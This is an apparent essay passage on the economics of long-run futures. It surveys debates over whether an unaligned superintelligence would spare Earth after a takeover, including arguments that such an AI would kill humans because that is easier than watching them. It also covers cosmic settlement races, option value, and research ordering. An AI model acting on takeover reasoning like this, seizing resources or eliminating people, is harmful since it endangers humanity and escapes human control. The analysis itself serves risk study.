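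That estimate is for AIs as a whole, but a month can matter a great deal to one competitor in a race. If industry doubles every month, an owner who loses a month has half as much as they otherwise would when they meet their rivals. Humans who started with 99% of industry and lost one doubling to an AI would still hold 98%, but after seven lost doublings they would hold only 44%. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humans to die after an AI takeover is conflict between powerful AI systems, each of which must hurry or seize resources to win.

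Restraint by one side wouldn't even save the biosphere, since the other side could still produce enough waste heat to boil the oceans. A limit on waste heat works only if everyone has to obey it. A majority with 99% of the resources could probably enforce such a limit, and obeying it would then not put the majority at a disadvantage.

### Would a superintelligence leave Earth a little sunlight?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an unaligned superintelligence would not leave Earth alone just because the Solar System is so large, as some people expect. His 2024 essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, compares the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth to $77 out of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect him to give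 anyone $77. Similarly, an AI that left a gap for Earth in its shell of solar collectors would have slightly less of everything else it wanted, so it would leave one only if it cared about something on Earth.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect trade to protect Earth. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it assumes that both continue to exist. When cars replaced horses, many horses' work became worth less than their hay. Trade would preserve Earth's sunlight only if Earth used it to make something a superintelligence valued more than what the superintelligence could make with the same light.

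In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares similarly argues that an indifferent AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, so it would have reason to take the biosphere's chemical energy if extracting it yields more energy than it uses. He adds that humans who had built one superintelligence might build another, and that killing them looks easier than watching them forever.

Christiano accepts that Earth has some value as raw material, but guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. With so little at stake, even a very weak preference for or against human survival would outweigh the gain. Humanity would spend more than a trillionth of its resources, or about $100 a year, on all sorts of causes, including the environment and gods that most people don't believe in. He thinks an AI might easily care that much about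 the civilisation that created it. Carl Shulman, who agreed with nearly all of this, answered the worry about security by noting that several superintelligent police officers for every human would also take very few resources.

Soares responded that his post concerned only an AI that was completely indifferent. Yudkowsky similarly said that he was refuting one step, the inference from the size of the Solar System to human survival. He is right about that step, because an AI doesn't have a reason to spare humans just because doing so would take few of its resources. It does mean that a weak reason can be enough, and the real disagreement is over whether an unaligned AI would have one. Greenblatt puts the chance that such an AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive at perhaps 85%, and the chance that such a motive exists and is sufficient at about 70%. He offers these guesses in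 what he calls low-effort notes. A commenter under Redwood Research's post puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%.

Greenblatt lists several ways a small motive could fail. The AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, be in a race, or never act on such a minor priority. A small motive could also save people without saving the biosphere. An AI might boil the oceans and keep humans in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks might take only a trillionth of all resources. Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Keeping the forests as well would take much more energy.

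Several comments on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* questioned its analogy with Arnault. One reader objected that he has given large sums to charity. Another said that humans would be asking to keep what they already have, and that this is easier to grant than a gift. A third compared Earth's share of the Solar System's planetary mass with national parks' share of the land, but someone replied that parks take up a smaller share once land is weighted by economic output.

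One commenter argues that a superintelligence has a reason to keep humans alive, since it may later meet others that value them. He compares this to inheriting a work of art that costs a dollar a year to store. The heir doesn't care for it, but it may be worth keeping because there is a small chance that someone will one day pay a great deal for it. The argument is stronger for an aligned AI, because its own principals may later want what it preserved.

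### The value of putting off an irreversible loss

Economists have made this argument about canyons and forests. In *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967), John Krutilla suggested that technology might be making the old worry about running out of raw materials obsolete. He wrote that the central issue seemed to be providing "the amenities associated with un-spoiled natural environments" (quoted in Banzhaf 2017). Resources' *"Conservation Reconsidered" Turns 50* lists his reasons for valuing such places: people may use them, enjoy knowing that they exist, or want to keep the option of enjoying them later. In a shorter article, Krutilla (1967) added that neither markets nor governments are well equipped to handle the problems of preserving them.

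Technology can make electricity cheaper but can't replace the Grand Canyon. For example, a dam might save $10 million next year, with the saving shrinking by 2% a year as other sources of power improve. The canyon it would flood might be worth only $5 million next year, but its value would grow by 3% a year as people become richer and wild places rarer. At a discount rate of 5%, the dam's benefits have a present value of $143 million and the canyon's have one of $250 million, so the canyon is worth more even though a planner who compared only next year's figures would build the dam.

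Anthony Fisher (not Irving Fisher, of the separation theorem) complained in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (1972) that economists had said almost nothing about what society gives up when it clears a redwood forest or dams the Grand Canyon. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), he and Kenneth Arrow took up the further problem that nobody knows what such places will be worth. They begin by criticizing studies of pollution damage for treating uncertain quantities as if they were certain.

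For example, a trustee can either dam a valley now, which brings in 10 in each of two periods, or leave it wild, which brings in 4 in the first period. Before the second period, the trustee's principals will decide how much they care about the valley. If it is still wild, it is equally likely to be worth 24 or nothing to them in that period. Nobody can restore the valley after damming it.

| Plan | First period | Second period if they care | Second period if they don't | Expected total |
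|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam the valley now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Never dam it | 4 | 24 | 0 | 16 |
| Wait, then decide | 4 | 24 | 10 | 21 |

A trustee that replaced the uncertain 24 or 0 with its average of 12 would value building at 20 and leaving the valley wild at 16, so it would build. If it expects to learn which figure is right, it should wait, because the chance to learn raises the value of leaving the valley wild to 21. Economists call the extra 5 units quasi-option value. Waiting maximises the trustee's expected total, so the decision doesn't depend on caution.

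The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) explains that the argument holds only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and learning. If the principals never decided whether they cared about the valley, waiting would gain nothing. If the trustee could remove the dam and restore the valley for less than 12, it should build now and restore the valley if the principals turned out to care. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, adds that some conclusions change when an owner can develop part of the land instead of all or none.

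### Can factories make up for forests?

A loss can be undone by restoration or by compensation. Economists have long disputed whether produced capital, such as machines and buildings, can replace natural capital, such as forests, fisheries and a stable climate. Supporters of "weak sustainability", a view associated with Robert Solow, hold that each generation should pass on enough total capital, whatever its form. Supporters of "strong sustainability", among them Herman Daly, answer that the two kinds often work only together, so that more fishing boats are no use once the fish have gone.

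The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one kind of capital can replace the other. In the standard formula with equal weights, a person who starts with one unit of each needs the following amounts of produced capital to stay as well off.

| Elasticity of substitution | After losing half of nature | After losing all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 units | 4 units |
| 1 | 2 units | No amount is enough |
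| 1/2 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

Engineers can settle the technical part of the dispute, such as whether factories can make a good substitute for timber. But whether people would accept a perfect simulation of a rainforest in place of the real one depends on their final goals. Even Solow thought it made sense to preserve certain unique assets, such as Yosemite, for their own sake.

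A trustee therefore can't look up the elasticity before it starts work. It could store genomes, seeds and detailed maps and replant later if its principals will care only that forests of some kind exist, but no archive is enough if they will care about these particular forests, with their unbroken history.

### Sparing things before anyone has asked for them

Under the turnpike theorem, owners can put off choosing their final mix of goods because producers can make more of every good in it. That assumption fails for a biosphere, since nobody can turn power stations into an ancient rainforest in the last year of the plan. A trustee that doesn't know its principals' final goal therefore has to keep irreplaceable things from the beginning, even if a trustee for a paperclip maximiser would use them at once.

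For a patient trustee without rivals, sparing Earth is well worth the small sacrifice. Suppose that it means giving up a billionth of all resources, and that principals who turned out to love Earth would consider its loss as bad as losing 1% of all resources. Sparing it is then worthwhile if the chance that they will love it is more than one in ten million. The plan is also nearly goal-neutral, since even a patient paperclip maximiser would lose only about a billionth of its paperclips. A plan that used up Earth could leave someone who cared only about the biosphere with nothing they value.

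Damming the valley at once beats waiting if the trustee can reinvest the first period's income and it grows by more than about 17% by the second. The 6 units of income lost by waiting are then worth more than the 7 units gained by keeping the valley until the decision. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, because a trust that falls behind in a race may never regain its share. In these cases, the plan that keeps the most options open is not the one that grows fastest. The trustee can avoid choosing between them only if it can build elsewhere at little extra cost, such as in a desert, on the Moon or in open space.

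The AI also needs some idea of what its principals might want to keep. Sparing Earth and the Sun would give up very little, and so would preserving the night sky, since the 9,000 or so stars visible to the naked eye are about one ten-millionth of the galaxy's stars. But if the principals might want every world left in its natural state, no plan to gather resources from those worlds would be compatible with that goal.

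## Is the best way to settle space the same for every goal?

People who want other worlds left in their natural state would need every possible settler to respect that wish. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, considers what might happen if nobody could enforce any rules on settlers. He concludes that those at the frontier would care mainly about reaching the next place first, and would use up whatever helped them do it. A trustee that did the same might have little left for its principals, but if it refused, other settlers might reach every place before it did.

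### Why the frontier selects for speed

In Hanson's model, self-reproducing ships called seeds travel between "oases" such as stars. A seed that lands at an unoccupied oasis builds a colony from local material, and the colony later launches its own seeds. Whoever arrives first gets the oasis. Colonists differ in what they want, each colony decides for itself, and the process goes on long enough for the fastest colonists to pull ahead.

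Suppose a colony has R resources to spend on seeds, each seed costs C, and A seeds have to set out for one to survive the dust and cosmic rays on the way. The colony's expected number of successors is then

G = R/(C · A).

The speed of its line of descent is the distance between successive landings divided by the time between them, which includes the years a colony spends growing before it launches. The fastest line with a G of at least 1 ends up at the frontier, since a line with a lower G dies out.

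For example, one kind of colonist might launch 100 seeds at half the speed of light, while another uses the same resources to launch 10 seeds at four fifths of the speed of light. If nine in ten seeds of either kind fail, the slower kind averages ten successors per colony and the faster kind averages one, but the faster kind still reaches the frontier first. If the faster kind averaged more than one successor per colony, a variant could overtake it by launching fewer seeds at a higher speed. Hanson therefore finds that, at a stable frontier, an average of only one of the seeds each colony launches survives to found another colony.

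Frontier colonists would also give up a great deal for sturdier seeds. If the danger is constant along the route, colonists whose seeds can penetrate twice as far need only the square root of the original number. A million of these seeds are worth as much as a trillion plain ones, and so are a thousand seeds that can penetrate twice as far again.

Colonies that fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, so they chase the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks, which represent resources that take too long to exploit, such as most of a star's mass. He suggests that such a wave of colonisation may have passed through our region long ago, which would explain why astronomers see so much unused matter.

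Hanson says he has not modelled property rights, coordination between colonies, or slower waves of settlers with other preferences. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

### Expanding first and enjoying it later

Carl Shulman answered the argument in 2012 on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagines two civilisations that start expanding at about the same time from nearby places. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they too can travel at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then turn to making people happy.

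The Eudaimonians' probes have to carry their goal. Shulman expects any self-replicating probe to need a library of technology and star maps, perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes) in size. Instructions about welfare might add a billionth to that. Since engines, factories and shielding weigh far more than the library, he estimates that the instructions might slow the probe by only a trillionth. When the Locusts had gone 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year, or about four days, behind. Differences in the spacing of stars or a few bad collisions would matter much more.

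The instructions need not contain the final goal. Shulman notes that they could require the probe to obey further orders that travel behind the frontier. Principals who have not yet chosen a goal would then gain influence that they could direct later.

A slightly slower civilisation can still lose nearly everything if the race is long enough. Suppose two civilisations start D light years apart and the slower one's speed is lower by a small fraction ε. The slower one gets first to everything inside a sphere with a radius of about D/(2ε), and the faster one gets first to everything outside it. The table assumes that the two start ten light years apart and that the reachable universe has a radius of 15 billion light years. It ignores luck and the expansion of space.

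| Speed penalty | Radius of the slower civilisation's region | Share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 light years | Practically nothing |
| 1 in a million | 5 million light years | Less than a billionth |
| 1 in a billion | 5 billion light years | About 4% |
| 1 in a trillion | 5 trillion light years | Almost half |

Shulman's argument therefore works only if the penalty is tiny and the race has a limit. In an endless universe full of unclaimed stars, even a penalty of one trillionth would eventually be too large. The expansion of the universe limits the race by carrying distant galaxies out of reach.

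He also assumes that the probes keep their original goals. Animals evolve because copying introduces errors, but computers can correct these errors by comparing redundant copies. One commenter, apparently Hanson, replied that competing hard now and enjoying the proceeds later takes a lot of foresight and self-control. The response was that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

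The two civilisations do behave differently behind the frontier. Locusts who had fallen behind might take apart a whole solar system for a 1 in 10 trillion chance of catching up, or dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes whose observations would speed up the leaders by a trillionth. The Eudaimonians would do such things only if they gained more resources than they used. As the universe filled up, there would be less left to gain, and they would have no reason to burn the last places they reached.

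### Whom one can bargain with

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to the problem and asked whether good values could still lose if AI did all the work and people could align it. He separated two concerns that he thinks others have treated as one.

In one kind of case, competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. Carlsmith's example is Hanson's race. If two equal civilisations, one of them a paperclip maximiser, race for 100 galaxies and burn 40 as fuel, each ends up with 30. An agreement to travel more slowly would have given each 50. Both want the agreement, so the only difficulty is making and keeping it, which Carlsmith hopes better technology will make easier.

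In the other case, one side's values themselves give it an advantage, so the strategy-stealing assumption fails. An agent with locust-like values wants only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust arriving at a new galaxy might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. The paperclip maximiser would find this crazy, since it wanted to make paperclips from that galaxy. It would gladly join a pact against burning galaxies, but the locust would not, because it likes burning them. Carlsmith compares offering to cooperate with a locust to offering to cooperate with a leopard.

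This may rule out less than he suggests. A locust would never promise to save fuel, but if the alternative was a war that slowed its expansion, it might accept a border that left it free to burn its own territory.

Carlsmith lists other values that might be an advantage in a long expansion. An agent that doesn't mind what its descendants want doesn't have to spend resources keeping their goals fixed. An agent that never asks whether its methods cause suffering can move sooner than one that does. He also worries that agents that come to value growth for its own sake will gradually outcompete those that value it only as a means.

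Where bargaining fails, the remaining option is to prevent such agents from arising or becoming powerful, for example by banning their creation or limiting reproduction, weapons and settlement. Carlsmith finds these measures frightening because the authority enforcing them could become tyrannical or stagnate, but he still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of such restraint. He also grants that a locust world might not be worthless, since locusts would have to be intelligent to build spaceships, and consciousness might come with intelligence.

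### What speed costs

Whether a goal that saves resources is at a disadvantage depends on how much speed a burned galaxy can buy. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates this for civilisations that can turn mass into energy perfectly. If a launcher makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to propel them, their speed is

v = c · √(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light.

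| Share of mass used as energy | Speed | Probes launched, relative to the first row | Time behind light after 10 billion light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.866c | 100% | 1.5 billion years |
| 90% | 0.995c | 20% | 50 million years |
| 99% | 0.99995c | 2% | 500,000 years |

Carlsmith's 1% speed gain is impossible at 0.995c, because light itself is only 0.5% faster. Smaller gains can still decide who arrives first, so the locust can keep its advantage, but only by giving up a great many probes.

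A probe's speed then has other limits. The probe has to carry fuel to stop, so even with a perfect rocket it must be 3.7 times as heavy as its payload at 0.87c and about 20 times as heavy at 0.995c. Interstellar gas also hits it like a beam of protons, which would heat a cube one metre across to the melting point of iron at about 0.997c. A long, thin probe could go faster. Once all parties travel at the same physical limit, burning more fuel gives none of them an advantage.

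Sending probes across the reachable universe would take only a small share of its resources. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong found in 2013 that a small fraction of a solar system's resources could send self-replicating probes to every reachable galaxy, though they did not design the plan for speed. In *Space races*, Sandberg calculates that a whole solar system's resources could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes at about 0.96c towards each of the 10^22 or so stars in the reachable universe. He also considers a speed at which a clock on board would run 100 million times slow. By his scaling, these launches would take about 100 million times the resources of launches at 0.87c, which one solar system could supply. They would therefore need the resources of at most about 100 million solar systems, or a thousandth of the stars in a large galaxy.

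Long flights also leave more galaxies intact, because fewer have to be burned as launch sites. If each burned galaxy founds b others, roughly (b − 1)/b of all galaxies belong to the last generation, which nobody needs to burn. That is half with b = 2 and 99.9% with b = 1,000. Hanson's frontier has b = 1, so a chain of ten galaxies would leave only the tenth intact. His seeds make many short hops, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's probes cross most of the distance in one or a few flights, which also leaves less time for selection.

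Sandberg concludes that fast settlement need not waste much, except when rivals are already at the speed limit. These rivals might launch enormous numbers of probes, each with a small chance of success, and this could consume any amount of resources.

His races also show that gathering resources first can be the quickest way to reach a distant target. In one example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources flies directly to a star 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group would need 361 years to fly directly, but if it first spends between about 7 and 40 years harvesting nearby systems, it can arrive after 214. The richer group could have avoided being overtaken by settling those systems itself. In this example, the accumulation plan is the same whatever the group wants to do at the star.

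When two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins every target, because it can send a faster probe wherever the other sends one. This is worse for the poorer group than Taylor's copying result, in which 1% of the players can expect about 1% of the shares. Humans with 99% of all resources might take everything, but only if they started on time and acted together. A poorer rival would do best to launch early and in secret, or to concentrate on a few targets.

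### Delay for everyone, and delay behind a rival

Christiano holds that a delay of some decades hardly matters for settling the universe. Sandberg's figures make it possible to check. Because of cosmic expansion, a traveller who left today at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 4.71 billion parsecs away, or about 15.4 billion light years. Each year of waiting brings that limit about one light year closer. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the share of reachable galaxies lost per year is about

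3/(15.4 billion), or 1 in 5 billion.

| Delay for everyone | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 in 10 billion |
| 30 years | 6 in a billion |
| 1,000 years | 2 in 10 million |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |

If 10^22 stars are reachable, each year of delay still puts about two trillion of them out of reach. But for a patient agent that values every star equally, a 30-year pause is worthwhile if it raises the chance of using the rest well by more than six in a billion. Christiano is right about a delay that everyone shares, at least if no aliens are about to claim the same galaxies. Someone who discounts the future heavily would care more about the 30 years than about the lost galaxies.

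A delay matters much more if it affects only one side. If a rival leaves the solar system 30 years earlier and travels just as fast, it arrives 30 years earlier everywhere. The humans could then lose all the galaxies instead of six in a billion.

They could recover if their ships were faster. A ship at speed v₂ that leaves d years after a ship at speed v₁ arrives first at any distance L for which

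L · (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

A ship travelling at 0.97c catches up with one that left 30 years earlier at 0.96c after about 2,800 light years. Those who start late would lose the nearby stars but could still reach other galaxies first. Sandberg notes that over a billion light years, it is worth waiting a year to increase speed by one part in a billion. Decades of research before launch may therefore save time, but only while faster ships are still possible. If a rival's probe already travels at the maximum possible speed, a late starter never catches up unless that probe fails.

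In a 1998 email exchange with Wei Dai, Hanson wrote that if colonists slip ahead of a colonization wave already moving at the fastest sustainable speed, the resources law enforcement needs to catch them grow roughly exponentially with their lead. A majority that wants to divide the galaxies by agreement would therefore need to control launches from the start.

### Can latecomers take what others have settled?

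Arriving first matters less if a stronger party can later drive the settlers out. A commenter on the forum version of Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that space conflict mostly favours defence at perhaps 80%. On this view, leaving locusts unchecked loses about 20% of the future's value in expectation. That figure is right only if everything is lost in the other 20% of cases and nothing is lost when defence dominates. If locusts also peacefully settled a tenth of the galaxies in the defence-dominant cases, the expected loss would be 28%. The commenter adds that serious precautions would still be necessary wherever defence didn't dominate, or while people were unsure whether it did.

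The AI researcher Beren Millidge defends the optimistic view in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, an essay from 2025. He imagines a war between two equally advanced civilisations, each in control of a whole galaxy, about 2.5 million light years apart. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours explains the argument in a 2026 video. It considers three weapons:

- Lasers powered by all the stars of a galaxy could deliver enough energy to take Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, and would arrive without warning. But the attackers would be aiming at where things were 2.5 million years earlier, and their beams would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but not habitats that kept changing course.
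- Projectiles at 90% of the speed of light could steer towards a moving target. They would also give the defenders up to 250,000 years of warning, and a small push from a nearby laser would make them miss. Such a push takes far less energy than the launch.
- Invasion ships would have to carry fuel to slow down, and their exhaust would point at the people they hoped to surprise. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge adds that braking with magnetic sails would also give the ships away, because the drag would make them radiate in every direction.

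According to Wiblin, the best defence is to draw the hydrogen out of the stars and spread it among billions of habitats on shifting orbits. This suits a paperclip maximiser or anyone who wants computation, but it is much worse for people who love Earth, because Earth has to stay near a star on an orbit that an enemy could predict billions of years ahead. In this case, the owner's final goal affects how secure its territory is, even if it doesn't affect how fast the owner expands.

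The argument for peace also depends partly on what the attacker wants. Millidge thinks war would usually be irrational because it would use up more resources than the conquered galaxy was worth, and Wiblin points out that even a paperclip maximiser would make more paperclips by staying at home. A locust that enjoyed using up resources would not weigh those losses in the same way. It would still prefer an empty galaxy to a defended one, but once no empty ones were left, it might attack for as long as it had fuel.

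Millidge, who says he is not a physicist, assumes that attacker and defender are about equal, that the defender is mature and well prepared, and that nothing travels faster than light. He expects a young civilisation to be highly vulnerable to a first strike. An attacker with the resources of a thousand galaxies might also overwhelm defences that could stop an equal. If he is broadly right, the first settlers of a galaxy will probably keep it. From this, Wiblin infers that a land grab lasting a few million years will largely decide who owns the universe.

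### Settlers who have not made up their minds

If whoever arrives first keeps the territory permanently, people who want to think before they act seem to be at a disadvantage. The commenter who gave the 80% figure lists a race to launch probes as another way the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, because it would favour the less reflective.

Shulman's "further orders" remove much of this worry. Suppose people launch probes at 0.96c and then reflect for a thousand years. A radio message with their conclusions would overtake the probes about 24,000 light years out, well within our galaxy. Probes that had landed closer to home could hold their stars unused until the message came. Even after a million years of reflection, the message would overtake the probes still in flight at 24 million light years, before they had reached most galaxies. The principals would have to make sure nobody could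 forge the orders.

Launching still settles some things in advance. Sandberg warns that nobody can enforce coordination over large distances, so bad ground rules could cause major waste unless people corrected them before the settlers lost contact. The same commenter mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical event that would destroy everything and that a small group might be able to trigger. If it is possible, the probes would need a way to police it wherever they went.

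Some agreements may have to be made before reflection. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while they share uncertainty. For example, two groups with equal chances of winning every galaxy might both prefer a guaranteed half. Once they learned which of them had the faster ships, the faster group would no longer have a selfish reason to agree.

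### Staying at home

Several astronomers expected advanced civilisations to give up expansion. Hanson quotes Michael Papagiannis, who thought in 1984 that only societies that replaced material growth with other goals would survive. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves before they could spread. They recognised that virtually every state and individual would then have to be peaceful.

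Selection works against such restraint unless everyone shares it. *The Great Filter* describes how colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered by others. Whether this matters to those who hold back depends on their goal. People who want good lives on Earth need very little of the universe, so they lose nothing when others settle the rest, provided those others leave them in peace.

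Other people may not want anyone to settle space, because they value untouched worlds or fear that settlement would spread suffering and war. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies to one such critic, Phil Torres. It accepts that any strategy for humanity's cosmic future should consider the risk of suffering, but argues that his picture of conflict is largely flawed and that delaying or preventing a flourishing future in space is a greater danger.

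Someone who agrees with Torres would think that a trustee that fills the galaxies with factories does harm that no later compensation can make up for. Yet doing nothing would leave the galaxies to whoever launched first. If this person couldn't get a ban on launches that everyone obeyed, the best remaining plan might be to send fast probes to claim each galaxy, guard it and otherwise leave it alone. Until they arrived, those probes could be almost identical to the ones sent by the Eudaimonians and the paperclip maximiser.

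## Does the order of research depend on the goal?

People who want to fill the galaxies, guard them or turn them into paperclips would all want the fastest probe that physics allows, so they would eventually do much of the same engineering. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) makes a similar claim about technology in general, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if research and development never effectively stop, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If this is right, two civilisations with different final goals would end up with the same basic capabilities, even if they developed them in a different order.

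### The same toolkit in the end

Bostrom's reason is that neglected problems get easier. As instruments and general understanding improve, a problem that nobody funded may eventually take very little effort to solve, or someone may reach the same capability by another route. A paperclip maximiser that did no medical research would still build better microscopes, computers and machine tools. Once these were good enough, it could probably cure most diseases with little further work, though it might never do so.

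The conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to reach. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though other research continued, for example because everyone obeyed a permanent ban on it.

Final goals might also affect how early research stops. People who want a comfortable life on one planet might stop once they have it, while a paperclip maximiser would continue for as long as it expected another invention to yield more paperclips than the research used up. Developing technologies in the wrong order could also cause a catastrophe that ends research for everyone, so the order could change which technologies are eventually developed.

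### Research follows demand

Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, studies how profit steers research. His usual example is a choice between inventing machines for skilled workers and for unskilled ones. Acemoglu (2014), in *Directed Technological Change*, teaches that inventors earn more from a technology if the goods it helps make sell at higher prices (the price effect) or if it has a larger market (the market size effect).

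These effects can oppose each other. If the number of skilled workers doubles, their machines have twice as many users, but the goods the workers make become cheaper. The reward for inventing such machines rises by half if the price of the goods falls by a quarter, but drops by a fifth if the price falls by 60%. Whether the reward rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, because the price falls less when buyers can easily use these goods in place of others.

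Final goals influence research through spending. A population that wants long lives spends more on medicine and so attracts more medical research. But while a paperclip maximiser and a human trust are still accumulating resources, they would mostly buy power stations and chip factories, and so would attract research into the same things.

A small trust could ignore its principals' wishes when choosing what to research. If the maximiser would pay well for a better way to draw wire, the trust could invent one, sell it and use the money for hospitals. This extends the separation theorem from factories to inventions, but only when the invention has a buyer. Inventions that protect everyone are hard to sell because people can benefit without paying, so the actors who most want the protection may have to fund the research themselves.

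### Growth first, or wire first?

Suppose an owner's research team can develop two technologies, one at a time, and each takes ten years. The growth technology adds 2 percentage points to the yearly return on all capital. The wire technology doubles the number of paperclips the owner can make from each unit of resources and is useless for any other goal.

An owner who will spend nothing for at least 20 years should research the growth technology first. Both technologies will be ready in time in either order, but starting with growth gives ten more years of faster growth, which leaves about 22% more resources. The same is true for a trust that wants hospitals and can research a hospital technology instead of the wire technology. If only 15 years remain, there is time for just one project. The growth technology would add about 10% to the final stock, while the wire technology would double the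 number of paperclips, so the maximiser should research the wire technology.

Spending along the way also changes the order. Take an owner who values the logarithm of what they get each year and has discount rate δ. Once ready, a technology that multiplies the value of spending by m adds log m every year. A technology that speeds up growth by Δg adds Δg after one year, twice that after two, and so on. The present values of these gains are about (log m)/δ and Δg/δ². The owner should start with whichever is larger, so growth comes first if

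Δg/δ > log m.

With Δg = 0.02 and m = 2, this is true when the discount rate is below about 2.9%. An owner who discounts at 1% researches growth first, and one who discounts at 5% researches wire first. A maximiser and a trust with the same discount rate would therefore agree about the order, while two owners who both want paperclips could disagree if their rates differ.

Owners with different goals agree more easily on what to research first when the general technology speeds up research itself. If better research tools take ten years to develop and then shorten every later project from ten years to one, an owner who starts with the tools waits 11 years for the wire technology instead of ten. Few goals are so urgent that the extra year matters. It might matter to someone who loves whales and expects a disease to kill the last of them in ten and a half years.

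### Protection before danger

The order matters most when one technology is dangerous and another would make it safe. Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for putting the protective one first. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes delaying technologies that increase a risk and advancing those that reduce it. It distinguishes defensive, safety and substitute technologies. A vaccine defends against a virus, a lock that prevents an accidental launch makes a missile safer, and solar panels can replace a coal plant.

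The idea has ancient precedents. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes how the followers of Mo Zi, in China's Warring States era, spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical. Sandbrink and colleagues add that the approach works only if someone can predict what a technology will do and can change when it arrives, which they think is sometimes possible.

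Whether an owner should accept the delay can depend on the final goal. Suppose the growth technology above also has a 2% chance each year of destroying civilisation until the team develops a protective technology, which takes another ten years. Developing the growth technology first creates an 18% chance of losing everything over those ten years. Developing the protection first removes that risk but postpones the faster growth by ten years, which leaves about 18% fewer resources at the end.

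A patient paperclip maximiser would be almost indifferent to whether protection came first, since it values an 82% chance of all the paperclips about as much as a guaranteed 82% of them. People who would hardly miss a fifth of their resources should clearly begin with protection. If the risk were 1% a year, these people would still want protection first, but the maximiser would accept the risk, because it would expect to lose fewer paperclips to a 10% chance of ruin than to the delay. If the danger were a plague, which doesn't harm machines, the maximiser would have little reason to wait.

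Once a capability exists, developers can also change who gets it first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applies this to AI systems that could help both attackers and defenders of computer networks. It sets out three approaches that developers can combine to strengthen defenders while limiting misuse: promoting access, managing access and denying access by default.

### How much of the research should go to safety?

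Owners can also work on growth and safety at the same time, in which case they have to choose how to divide their effort. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derives a rule for spending of every kind that reduces the risk of extinction, including research. If s is the share of income an owner should spend on it, then

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

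Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is how many years of present consumption a person's remaining life is worth. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times average yearly consumption. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

That is a cautious estimate. In Jones's main calculation, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove half of that removable risk. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of income for ten years, even if future generations are given no weight. Jones adds the value of future generations to the value of life. By his equation, an owner who valued survival twice as much should spend about 23%, and one who valued it a fifth as much should spend nothing.

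Jones finds that spending isn't worthwhile in some cases, mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. But he told Stanford GSB (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, models the division of scientists directly. Some make discoveries that increase consumption, and others make discoveries that increase safety. A 1% rise in consumption raises the yearly risk of catastrophe, h, by a per cent, and a 1% rise in safety lowers it by b per cent. Let V be the number of years of present consumption that survival is worth. If both kinds of knowledge grow equally fast and their value changes at the same rate, the best ratio of safety scientists to consumption scientists is

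bhV/(1 − ahV).

The top is the gain from 1% more safety, and the bottom is the gain from 1% more consumption minus the harm from the risk it adds. The table uses a yearly risk of 0.1% and the values from Aschenbrenner's illustration, a = 0.4 and b = 0.3.

| Survival is worth | Share of scientists working on safety |
|---|---|
| 20 years of consumption | 0.6% |
| 200 years | 6% |
| 1,000 years | 33% |
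| 2,000 years | 75% |

At 2,500 years, more consumption is no longer worth the risk it adds.

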